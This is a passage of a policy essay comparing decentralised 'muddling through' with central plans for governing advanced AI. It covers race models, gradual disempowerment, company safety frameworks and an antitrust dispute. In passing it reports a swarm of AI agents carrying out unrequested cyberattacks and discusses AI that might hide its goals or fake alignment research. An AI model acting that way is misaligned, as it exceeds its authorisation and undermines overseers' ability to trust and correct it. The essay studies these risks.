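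The reply also has a drawback for decentralists, because it makes deliberate design look more normal. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, reviewed the evidence and found that, where they can, people seem to evaluate and reshape their institutions in their own interest instead of adopting them blindly. He thought it unclear how much selection between cultural groups had contributed to human cooperation. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* summarises similar doubts from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that people learn from many others and from their own surroundings, so a custom seldom has a clear line of descent on which selection could act.

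If that is right, people at least partly designed many of the institutions Hayek admired, and it is harder to call further design a conceit. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* goes further and argues that people need deliberate policymaking to escape the effects of blind selection. Hayek's position was less extreme than the title of his book suggests. *Hayek and the Forces of History* notes that he allowed some use of reason in examining inherited rules. A decentralist who agrees with him on this can still object to designing everything at once, but not to all design.

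### What carries over to modern states

New Guinea clans are a poor guide to how fast a modern government can change. A legislature can copy a foreign law within a few years, without either country conquering the other. A nation may last 250 years, as Waring and colleagues estimate, but it will rewrite its laws many times in that period, so its lifespan is weak evidence of how quickly it learns. Rogers's snerdwumps also copy at random, whereas officials usually look for a country where a policy seems to have worked.

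The rate of change also differs between kinds of law. People's reasons for stealing have changed little in 1,000 years, so an old law against theft probably still works. Rules for new technologies are closer to the bottom row of the table. Assigning a single value of u to a whole legal system and concluding that it is obsolete would therefore be a mistake. Contract law may work well for companies that buy and sell AI services, even if it does nothing to contain a superintelligence.

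Modern states copy and revise policies much faster than clans did, but they still can only copy a policy that someone has tried in roughly the relevant conditions. Such trials exist for today's AI systems, and a regulator in one country can learn from accidents in another. Superintelligence has had no such trials, so the long record of evolved institutions is weak evidence about how they would handle it, though good evidence about how they handle today's systems.

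### A new regulator has no trials behind it either

Planners can't use this argument without weakening their own case. If institutions can be trusted only against dangers they have already faced, nobody should trust a world regulator that has faced none. Neither the Consortium in Plan A nor the body that MIRI's treaty would create has a track record. Planners can correctly reply that old institutions would also be facing superintelligence for the first time, but that only makes the two sides equal on this point.

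Expert design can go wrong in ways that only a trial reveals. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, and at most 8. It yielded 15 because, according to Bostrom, they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists were some of the best physicists in the world, and their problem was far better understood than how several governments and dozens of AI companies would behave under a new treaty.

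Planners can reduce the risk by combining familiar tools. Governments have long experience with inspections, licences and arms treaties, including useful experience of their failures. A simple halt like Plan S would rely more on these tools than Plan A would, because inspectors would not yet have to certify advanced systems as safe. But the tools can interact in new ways, and officials would have to learn on the job much of the practical skill that Scott called metis.

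A single world authority would also remove the variety that lets people notice a bad institution. At present, citizens of a badly run country can compare it with its neighbours. Bostrom concedes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, that government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way.

Plan A would keep more of this variety than a world government, since each country would regulate its own companies. If American regulators repeatedly missed faults that Chinese regulators caught, both might find out, especially as the research would be public. But all the countries would have the same ceiling on capability, so they could not learn from one another whether it was too high.

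## What muddling through takes for granted

Setting up an untested regulator and going without one are both gambles. Vitalik Buterin made this point in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that Plan A's critics call it naive about how well people can coordinate but see nothing naive in assuming that the arrival of superintelligence will go well by default. Buterin thinks Plan A is naive too, but if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, he would consider every other option "naive squared".

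His complaint is that having no plan is also a plan, with assumptions that its supporters seldom state or defend. Many people who would rather muddle through have indeed never said what must be true for it to work, but some have. Krier says he expects many specialised systems and no sudden leap. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing*, an essay that describes a good future without a global slowdown, states at the start that it assumes AI improves gradually and power stays divided among many parties for at least the next few years.

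### When small steps are enough

Yehezkel Dror, a political scientist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, answered Lindblom in *Muddling Through: Science or Inertia?* (1964). He argued that small steps are an adequate way to make policy only under three conditions:

1. Present policies produce broadly satisfactory results, in the eyes of policymakers and the groups they depend on, so small improvements are enough.
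2. The problems stay much the same.
3. The means of dealing with the problems stay much the same.

Dror's clearest example was military technology, where generals who improve their old plans a little each year end up well prepared for the previous war. He also worried about how officials would use Lindblom's article. According to *Incrementalism and Implementation*, a set of lecture notes from Harding University, Dror objected that the method makes inertia and the status quo respectable.

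Today's AI meets the first condition fairly well. Employment has held up, and companies have caught some serious faults before release. But satisfactory results so far are only weak evidence about a policy whose main harms come later. The Prussian foresters in Scott's example could have reported satisfactory results for nearly a century.

The second condition holds for some of AI's problems. Fraud, faulty medical software and biased hiring tools resemble problems that regulators already handle, and they will probably look similar next year. Controlling an AI system that does research better than its supervisors, and might hide its goals, would be a different kind of problem. Officials could not solve it by making small changes to consumer protection law.

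People pay less attention to the third condition, but it may be the hardest to meet. Companies increasingly use AI to test and supervise other AI, and officials have little experience with AI supervisors that change every few months. Some of the tools governments have now may also stop working. Krier wants governments to keep their options open, but a government that waits five years before deciding whether to track chips may find that dangerous training runs have become too easy to hide.

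Plan A has trouble with the third condition too, because it depends on vast numbers of AI researchers that nobody has yet managed or checked. But Plan A doesn't claim that small changes to present policy will be enough.

### Lindblom's defence

In *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), Lindblom argued that small steps need not mean slow change. Speed depends on how frequent the steps are as well as how large, and small steps can be more frequent because they provoke less opposition. A regulator that raised a fee by 10% every month would have raised it almost tenfold after two years. Blokland defends Lindblom on similar grounds in *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*. He writes that critics such as Dror mistook a preference for marginal changes for conservatism, though that preference implies nothing about the pace or direction of the changes.

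Lindblom also treated policy changes as more or less incremental. In examples that Harding University reproduces, he called changing the discount rate (the interest rate at which a central bank lends to other banks) extremely incremental. He considered creating the Federal Reserve less incremental, but he didn't consider abolishing money incremental at all. On this scale, a law that makes companies register their AI chips is a small step, and an agency to license data centres might be comparable to the Federal Reserve. A worldwide ceiling on AI capability is a much larger step. So governments could adopt some of Plan A by muddling through, whatever they thought of the rest.

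This is a good answer to the complaint that small steps are slow, but it is less useful when the problem keeps changing. Frequent steps help officials learn only if they see the result of one before they take the next. If each change takes a year to show its effects, a regulator that acts every month will have taken twelve steps before it can judge the first. The regulator could wait for results, but it would then lose the speed that Lindblom promised.

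Lindblom also conceded that bargaining between interest groups works badly on the largest questions, such as the distribution of wealth and the powers of corporations, because business has a privileged position and people seldom debate such questions. An AI company's freedom to build whatever it can is arguably one of these questions. He also thought small steps should go along with speculative, even utopian, thinking about distant futures. Krier dislikes Plan A partly because it is a story with specific dates that runs to 2040, but Lindblom would have found such a story useful, provided that nobody treated it as a set of instructions.

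### The plans companies already have

The leading AI companies are not quite muddling through. Mowshowitz describes Plan D, the race to superintelligence, as the path the world was on before Claude Mythos and is mostly still on. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI has long intended to use such systems for safety work. In July 2023 it set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher within four years, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. So a company can make and then drop a plan for one of the most important problems in AI without anybody outside having a say.

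Google DeepMind has been more explicit about its assumptions. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), its researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues list the beliefs behind their work and argue for each. One is that capabilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort gradually increase. They allow that progress could still be rapid in calendar time, because AI might speed up the research. The paper shows that the present course has some stated assumptions, though it covers only one company's technical work and not what governments should do.

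Convergence Analysis, a research group, has a stricter standard for plans. Its "theory of victory" combines a lasting state in which the danger from AI is negligible with a plausible strategy for reaching it. Getting lucky doesn't qualify, because people can't act on it. OpenAI's target meets at most half of this standard, since it gives a date for an automated researcher but no stable state that should follow. The group also worries that people in AI governance are pursuing incompatible theories without saying so, and wants them to make their preferences explicit.

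Hayek's followers can reasonably reply that he wanted companies to make their own plans. OpenAI's schedule is no more a central plan than a car maker's schedule for a new engine. If OpenAI's schedule fails, a competitor with a better idea can succeed.

Muddling through works as long as the plans differ and the harm from a failure stays with the people responsible, and neither is certain with AI. A failed engine mostly hurts the company that built it and its customers, whereas a company that lost control of a superintelligence would put everyone at risk. And if several companies expect AI to do much of the work of aligning its successors, their plans differ less than they seem to. They could all fail for the same reason, perhaps because an AI system can produce convincing alignment research more easily than correct research.

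If Plan A is a highly leveraged bet, as Krier says, then so is relying on AI to solve alignment during a race, and a race leaves less time to notice that the bet has failed. But Plan A also relies on AI to solve alignment, only at a slower pace. Anyone who thinks, like Soares, that AI systems and their supervisors will probably settle on wrong answers has a reason to reject both.

### Institutions that stop needing people

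Muddling through also assumes that institutions will keep responding to complaints about their mistakes. Pal's *Assessing incrementalism* lists this kind of mutual adjustment between interests as one of five basic assumptions of Lindblom's theory. Mutual adjustment gives tolerable results only if most interests have someone to represent them and no group is strong enough to ignore the rest.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could remove this condition without any AI system seizing power. In their view, economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI became better and cheaper at most of these jobs, institutions could prosper while responding less to what people want.

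If workers produce 90% of a company's output and machines produce the rest, a strike stops nearly everything and the owners have to negotiate. If the shares are reversed, the owners lose only 10% of output and can probably wait. Workers still have the right to strike, but it has lost most of its force. A government that collects its revenue from data centres instead of wages has a similar reason to listen less to wage earners, as some oil states do.

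Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another. Companies that relied on AI would have more money to influence governments, and governments that depended on those companies would be reluctant to restrain them. Culture could change too, as people spent more time with AI companions and AI-made entertainment. Each step might look sensible to whoever took it. A manager who refused to automate, for example, would lose business to competitors who automated.

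The argument is awkward for decentralists because it assumes the gradual, divided world they expect. It doesn't depend on a sudden leap, a rogue system or a single disastrous release. *Gradual paths to collective flourishing* calls this danger "competitive erosion" and lists it as one of two ways to fail, the other being domination by a single power. Mowshowitz expects much the same result. He thinks people will hand more and more decisions to AI systems because those who don't will lose out, and that by the end they will be unable to reverse it.

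There are good objections. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich democracies court them because they vote. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so a government can keep answering to its citizens after it stops depending on their labour for much of its money. These cases are only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among working relatives who share some of their interests, and Norway still needs people to run its courts, police and army. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society that no longer needs people for any of this.

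Present evidence doesn't show such a society arriving soon. In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, someone who works on deploying AI wrote that more capable models had so far increased the demand for people to install them, because liability, procurement and office habits got in the way. The commenter added that AI could manage only 16% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of freelance jobs, even though those jobs avoid most such obstacles. As long as this continues, workers keep their bargaining power. The commenter thinks the obstacles will last because organisations change slowly, but slow change is what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

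Plan A has this problem too. Its citizen's dividend would replace wages with government payments, so people would depend on officials who no longer needed their work. Around 2040, the plan then transfers much of the government's power to AI systems. Its proponents would say that a deliberate transfer, after years of checking, is safer than drifting into one. That is plausible, but people would still be relying on institutions that could manage without them.

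### Ten steps at 90%

Decentralists can reply that a detailed plan takes even more for granted. Suppose a plan needs ten things to go right, each has a 90% chance, and none affects the others. The chance that all ten go right is:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

A plan with many steps will probably fail even if each step is likely to succeed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, had roughly this reaction when he first read Plan A. He thought "too many low probability things have to go right" and concluded that the plan was unrealistic. He then decided he had drawn the wrong conclusion, because the long list of requirements mainly shows that the problem is very hard. He now considers Plan A a good plan and the best available. Tyler John reacted the same way at first but still wants plans that are more nimble.

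Hobbhahn was right to reconsider, because a low chance of success counts against a plan only if an alternative would do better. His reconsidering doesn't improve the odds, and the best plan for a hard problem may still be unlikely to work.

The 35% also depends heavily on how the steps are related. Each step might succeed 98% of the time if governments take the danger seriously, but only 58% of the time if they don't. If there is an 80% chance that they do, each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the steps tend to succeed or fail together. It also matters whether the plan can survive a few failures. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the more accurate AI forecasters of 2025, thinks Plan A can, because verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments did the rest badly.

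| Assumption about the ten steps | Chance that the plan works |
|---|---|
| All ten must succeed, and they are independent | 35% |
| All ten must succeed, but they share a cause as described | 65% |
| Any eight are enough, and they are independent | 93% |

All three rows give each step the same 90% chance, so the first calculation proves very little by itself. Counting the events in the scenario doesn't help either, because any story about the next fourteen years contains unlikely details, most of which could change without affecting whether the plan works.

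The odds can also be worse than 35%, because some steps interfere with each other. Inspections strict enough to satisfy Washington may be stricter than Beijing will allow. Mowshowitz accepts a similar difficulty, which is that alignment must be hard enough to make Plan A necessary but easy enough for researchers to solve before the deal falls apart.

Muddling through also has requirements if superintelligence is on the way. Early failures must be small enough to survive, and companies and governments must act on them in time. Methods of supervision must keep working as AI improves. Competition must leave companies some room for caution, and people must keep enough influence to correct what goes wrong. If each of these five requirements has an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is about 33%, which is no better than the ten-step plan. The 80% is as arbitrary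 as the 90% was, but muddling through does not obviously have fewer requirements than a plan just because nobody wrote them down.

Decentralists would object that this makes their approach look more fragile than it is. They rely on many safeguards, any of which might catch a given mistake. Three independent safeguards that each work 60% of the time will catch it about 94% of the time. This advantage shrinks if the safeguards share a weakness. If each works 90% of the time against half of all mistakes and 30% of the time against the other half, each still averages 60%, but the chance that at least one catches a mistake falls to 83%. Shared causes make a whole chain of steps more likely to hold, which helps planners, but they also make it less likely that at least one backup works, which hurts decentralists.

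A decentralist who doubts that superintelligence is coming can drop most of these assumptions, because ordinary technologies require much less of institutions. Mowshowitz concedes that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050. So counting assumptions isn't enough to rank the two approaches. The ranking also depends on how likely superintelligence is and how large a mistake Plan A would be if it never came.

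The planners' reply weakens one premise of the knowledge-problem argument, that small steps from present policy can keep pace. If superintelligence is near, Dror's second and third conditions fail, and Lindblom's defence does not restore them. If AI remains an ordinary technology, the premise still holds. In both cases, the reply doesn't affect the central premise, because planners learn nothing about superintelligence by showing that decentralists are guessing too.

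Lindblom's own theory has fared similarly. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor reviewed it in *Incrementalism* (2015) and found that the case against comprehensive planning had grown stronger since 1959, because later research supported Lindblom's views on the limits of human thought and on conflicting preferences. The case for small steps had held up less well. Few people still defended them as a complete strategy, although many fields had adopted the individual techniques. On this evidence, Lindblom was right that planners know too little, but that does not make muddling through a safe default. This reply leaves the two sides roughly even, and to make the stronger case, planners would have to show that their plan can work with the little they know.

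## Is the failure one of knowledge or of incentives?

Decentralists count on independent actors to act on their knowledge, but planners also reply that competition gives AI companies strong reasons not to. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* grants that companies learn by trial and error today, but expects them to choose "what the market wants" over what is safer. A company that delays a model to make it safer loses customers to its rivals, while everyone, including those rivals, shares the benefit. Even a company that fully understands the danger might therefore not delay.

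If so, it would not help much that many separate people hold the relevant knowledge, because those people would have reasons to ignore it.

### A race between teams that know the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, turned this argument into a simple model:

1. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
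3. Each team's score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. With probability s, where s is the winner's level of safety, the AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.

If the winning team's AI works, that team gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Everyone gets 0 in a disaster. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1. The teams settle on a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

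Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, and µ is 2. If both teams know both numbers, the weaker team has nothing to lose, so it drops all precautions and scores 1.2. The stronger team can then afford a safety level of only 0.4, because any more would let its rival overtake it. It wins, with a 60% chance of disaster. In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is:

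s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

In this case, if each team knows only its own capability, its equilibrium safety level is half that capability. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose complete safety, because cutting corners would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the risk.

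The table gives the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities that teams might have, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

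Less enmity makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. A low µ makes it more dangerous, because a team can then gain more by cutting corners than by being more capable. More information about capabilities usually raises the risk, although in the last row, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

The model's assumptions are more useful to planners than its percentages. It assumes that every team knows exactly how likely each level of safety is to end in disaster, and the teams race anyway. In the first row, two teams that know only their own capabilities each have, on average, a one-in-three chance of winning safely. If both promised complete safety beforehand and kept the promise, each would have a one-in-two chance. But a team that expects its rival to break the promise would lose by keeping it.

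The simplified model assumes that teams choose once and can't react to one another, that the winner takes everything, and that each team knows its own s, which no real company does. It shows that incentives can cause failure even without ignorance, but not how much of the danger from AI comes from incentives.

### What publishing research does to a race

In the model, Plan A's public research looks like a mistake. Everyone would learn who was ahead and by how much, and as other companies caught up, the leader's advantage, Δ, would shrink towards zero. The leader then could not put any effort into safety without falling behind.

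But publication would also make winning less valuable. A company that could copy a rival's methods within weeks would lose less by coming second, and the planners say their policies would cut AI companies' profits dramatically. In the model, this lowers the enmity, e. The leader's safety is the gap divided by the enmity, Δ / e, so publication would leave the risk unchanged if it halved both, and would reduce the risk if it cut the enmity by a larger proportion than the gap.

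The result on information also depends on how much luck affects the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model by giving the team with the lower score some chance of winning. If team 1 is ahead by a margin k, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

They call m the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. When m is low, cutting corners adds little to the chance of winning, so knowing that a rival is close creates less temptation to do it. In the case they plotted, making capabilities public was riskier than keeping them private only when m was above 6.

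They think races become more decisive as researchers grow surer of what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments thought they knew roughly what a bomb would take, and the US spent heavily on building one. If AI follows this pattern, openness about capabilities would grow more dangerous as the race went on.

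Timing also matters because real companies can respond to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any moment and found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can conceal its work for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In another recent model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms also push the technology further into danger when they learn about their rivals more slowly. These results favour Plan A's openness, because information about what a company is doing now reassures its rivals. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model never get that information.

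Plan A also doesn't let the companies choose how safe to be. While regulators enforce a common ceiling on capability, a company that learns its rival is close behind can't do much in response. The original result becomes a serious worry if the deal collapses, because several countries would then resume the race knowing that they were nearly level.

Sharing research can also give the weaker side a reason to sign. In the example with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, a promise of complete safety would raise the leader's expected payoff from 0.4 to 1, but the weaker team would still get nothing. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They found that such a bargain can sometimes enforce itself, but when being ahead is very valuable, it does so only if the gap between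 the rivals is neither too small nor too large. Plan A offers China a similar bargain but is designed to close the gap, so it can't rely on the bargain enforcing itself for long and needs inspections too.

A laggard's behavior also depends on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A large gap is therefore fairly safe between moderate rivals, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap raised the risk between bitter enemies.

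### When companies would slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh's model supports a less pessimistic view of companies than the planners hold. Above a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate as safety research advances, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing is the only equilibrium when that risk is low, but when it is high, the firms slow to the pace of safety research without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

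This partly supports decentralists, since firms that fear losing their own future profits have a selfish reason for restraint. But they may still accept a risk that is far too high for everyone else. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and safety research advances only half as fast as the firms can. If they slowed to its pace, they would face no risk, but their profits would grow by only 5% a year. Both would then do better by racing unless the risk of disaster was above 5% a year. At a steady 4%, disaster would be more likely than not within 20 years, and both firms would still prefer to race, even if each trusted the other completely.

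The firms in this calculation count only their own lost profits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates two causes of racing: the contest for the prize and the harm that each company imposes on everyone else. An agreement among companies addresses the first much better than the second, because it could stop them from racing out of fear of each other but would not make them count the losses of people outside the industry.

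There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants competed in an idealised AI race. Those who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and they also responded to their opponents' latest moves. Risk appetite alone did not explain their choices. Because no lives or companies were at stake, the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

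### Developers who want to slow down together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, and acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" on companies not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said people must coordinate to survive it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

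Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September. It argued that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do whatever its rivals did. Then AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI responded favourably the same day.

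Antitrust law is an obstacle to the second step because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they offer customers. The legal analyst Nicholas Felstead had warned in June that the law might prevent even a verified pause (*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). Amodei wanted the government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to start work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

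Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their case. They allege that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would make subscriptions worth less. They object to competitors replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

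Decentralists have reason to take either side of this dispute. Krier wants people to settle conflicts by bargaining, and an agreement among four companies is a bargain that requires no central planner. But the plaintiffs' claim that competition produces responsible companies is also a decentralist argument. The public would bear much of the risk but has no part in the companies' bargain or their competition.

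There are also reasons to be suspicious of companies that ask for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive the race, but points out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Amodei wrote that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. An agreement might therefore appeal to companies in general, but the leading company might also want one for selfish reasons.

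### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have also rewritten their safety policies with competitors in mind. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, to let it adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly.

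In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It blamed both incentives and a lack of knowledge for the change. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.

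The race models predict these revisions, but a company that merely found its promises burdensome could give the same reasons. Some companies have also accepted disadvantages that rivals did not. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the market can spread responsible practices. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he says, those companies usually became much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and calls it very strong. Yet he evidently doesn't expect recruitment to be enough, because the same essay proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators,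 and would limit how fast companies may automate AI research.

### Governments have incentives too

Planners who want governments to correct companies' incentives have to explain why governments' own incentives would be better. Krier predicts that the plan would only replace the race between companies with a more dangerous one between states. The project's members reply that under Plan A, countries would at least have mechanisms for slowing down together. They are right that two governments may find it easier to agree than many companies would. In the model, going from five bitter rivals to two lowers the average risk from 67% to 42% when everyone's capability is public. But 42% is still a high risk, and states may be more hostile to each other than companies are.

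States can also abuse their powers or use them clumsily. Late on a Friday in June 2026, the White House used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, out of service. The administration cited a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon had reported. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, officials complained that Amodei had not taken the matter seriously enough. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence of danger was weak. If he is right, officials lacked knowledge, but they may also have wanted to show who was in charge.

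The planners would say this supports them, since the government did it without Plan A. They argue that a president can already take over a company's production under emergency law or ruin its business with export controls. This is a fair answer about a single abrupt decision, but it is less convincing about powers the plan would add, such as caps on robots and the sale of permits. A government that paid for a popular dividend with permit fees would have a reason to set the number of permits by revenue rather than by danger.

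Companies may also influence the rules to keep competitors out, which economists call regulatory capture. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's view that Silicon Valley libertarians expect this from nearly all regulation, while people elsewhere see regulation as a limit on corporate power. He considers both views too simple and says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies. Anyone can check that claim against a particular bill by asking which companies could comply most cheaply.

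### Talking a race into existence

Richard Ngo doubts that the US and China are bound to race. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries well before superintelligence, and he thinks this will make leaders cautious. In the US, Republicans remember censorship on social media and fear more of it from AI, while Democrats fear the power of technology entrepreneurs. China's leaders care a great deal about stability. He points out that during the Cold War, Americans argued over civil rights and Vietnam instead of uniting to outdo the Soviet Union, and that they raced hardest in space, where competition disturbed the rest of society least.

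Ngo thinks planners who take the race as given are helping to cause it, because they make racing seem normal and restraint seem naive. He compares them to the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The superpowers avoided nuclear war without such an attack, even though von Neumann's logic had seemed compelling. Ngo would start with regulation inside each country, which he thinks would give a later treaty firmer support.

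Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how he could be right. In its middle range of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and expectations decide which one two rivals with the same technology and the same profits choose. A widely read scenario in which neither side trusts the other could then do real harm. When the risk is low enough that racing is the only equilibrium, talking about trust would not change the outcome.

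The missile race of the 1950s is some evidence for Ngo's view. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that Khrushchev boasted of factories turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force came to believe that the Soviet Union was far ahead. America built missiles rapidly in response. In 1961 it learned that it was ahead, with 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. But planners can also cite this case, because inspectors would have exposed the boast.

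Amodei wants the US to coordinate with China on safety, and he welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents that the White House agreed on with China in September. He also wants to keep export controls and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Chinese leaders could easily read these positions as a plan to win the race and talk about safety afterwards.

### Prices carry both

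A follower of Hayek might reject the choice between knowledge and incentives, because prices supply both. In Hayek's example, users of tin learn from its rising price that they should economise, and they save money by doing so. They could easily ignore the information if they gained nothing by acting on it, and a reward for economising would be useless if nobody knew which metal to save.

AI companies pay market prices for chips, electricity and staff, but nobody charges them for the danger they impose on others. Economists would call this danger an externality and recommend correcting the incentive, for example with a tax equal to the expected harm. But whoever sets the tax has to estimate that harm without a market price to go by, so the knowledge problem also applies to the size of the tax.

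Incentives also affect what people find out. A company has a stronger commercial reason to find out whether customers like a model than to find a fault that would delay its release. After several years of this, its managers may sincerely believe that the model is safe. The assumption that everyone knows the danger would then be false because of the incentives.

Knowledge also affects what people want. Amodei says a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks that worry him now. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. Commercial pressure existed before and after this shift. New evidence persuaded Amodei, at least, so the planners are wrong if they mean that incentives explain everything.

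They don't need to claim that much. If developers who already agree about a danger would slow down together but not separately, better knowledge alone won't stop the race, whatever caused the lack of knowledge. The July statement is good evidence that many developers are in this position, though they are employees and mostly don't decide when their companies release models.

### Three remedies and what officials must know

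Governments could correct companies' incentives through liability, tradable permits or bans, which leave different amounts for officials to find out.

| | What officials must know | What they can leave to companies |
|---|---|---|
| **Liability** | After harm occurs, who caused it and how much it cost | How likely harm is and how best to prevent it |
| **Tradable permits** | How much computing power is safe in total, and who is using it | Which businesses get the computing power and what they do with it |
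| **Direct bans** | Which activity is too dangerous, and whether anyone is doing it | Everything outside the ban |

Liability fits Hayek's argument best because a court doesn't have to forecast anything, and a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to use what its own engineers know. The race model suggests that the effect could be large. For two bitter rivals who know neither their own capability nor each other's, with µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50% without liability. It falls to about 17% if whoever causes a disaster must also pay a penalty worth half the prize.

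Liability works well for faulty medical software but poorly for one-shot risks, because the company has to be able to pay for the damage. If a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of doing $100 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected bill is only $10 billion. If the disaster destroyed the courts, it would pay nothing. Governments could make companies buy insurance, or let courts award extra damages for near misses, but an insurer or a judge would then have to estimate the risk of something that had never happened.

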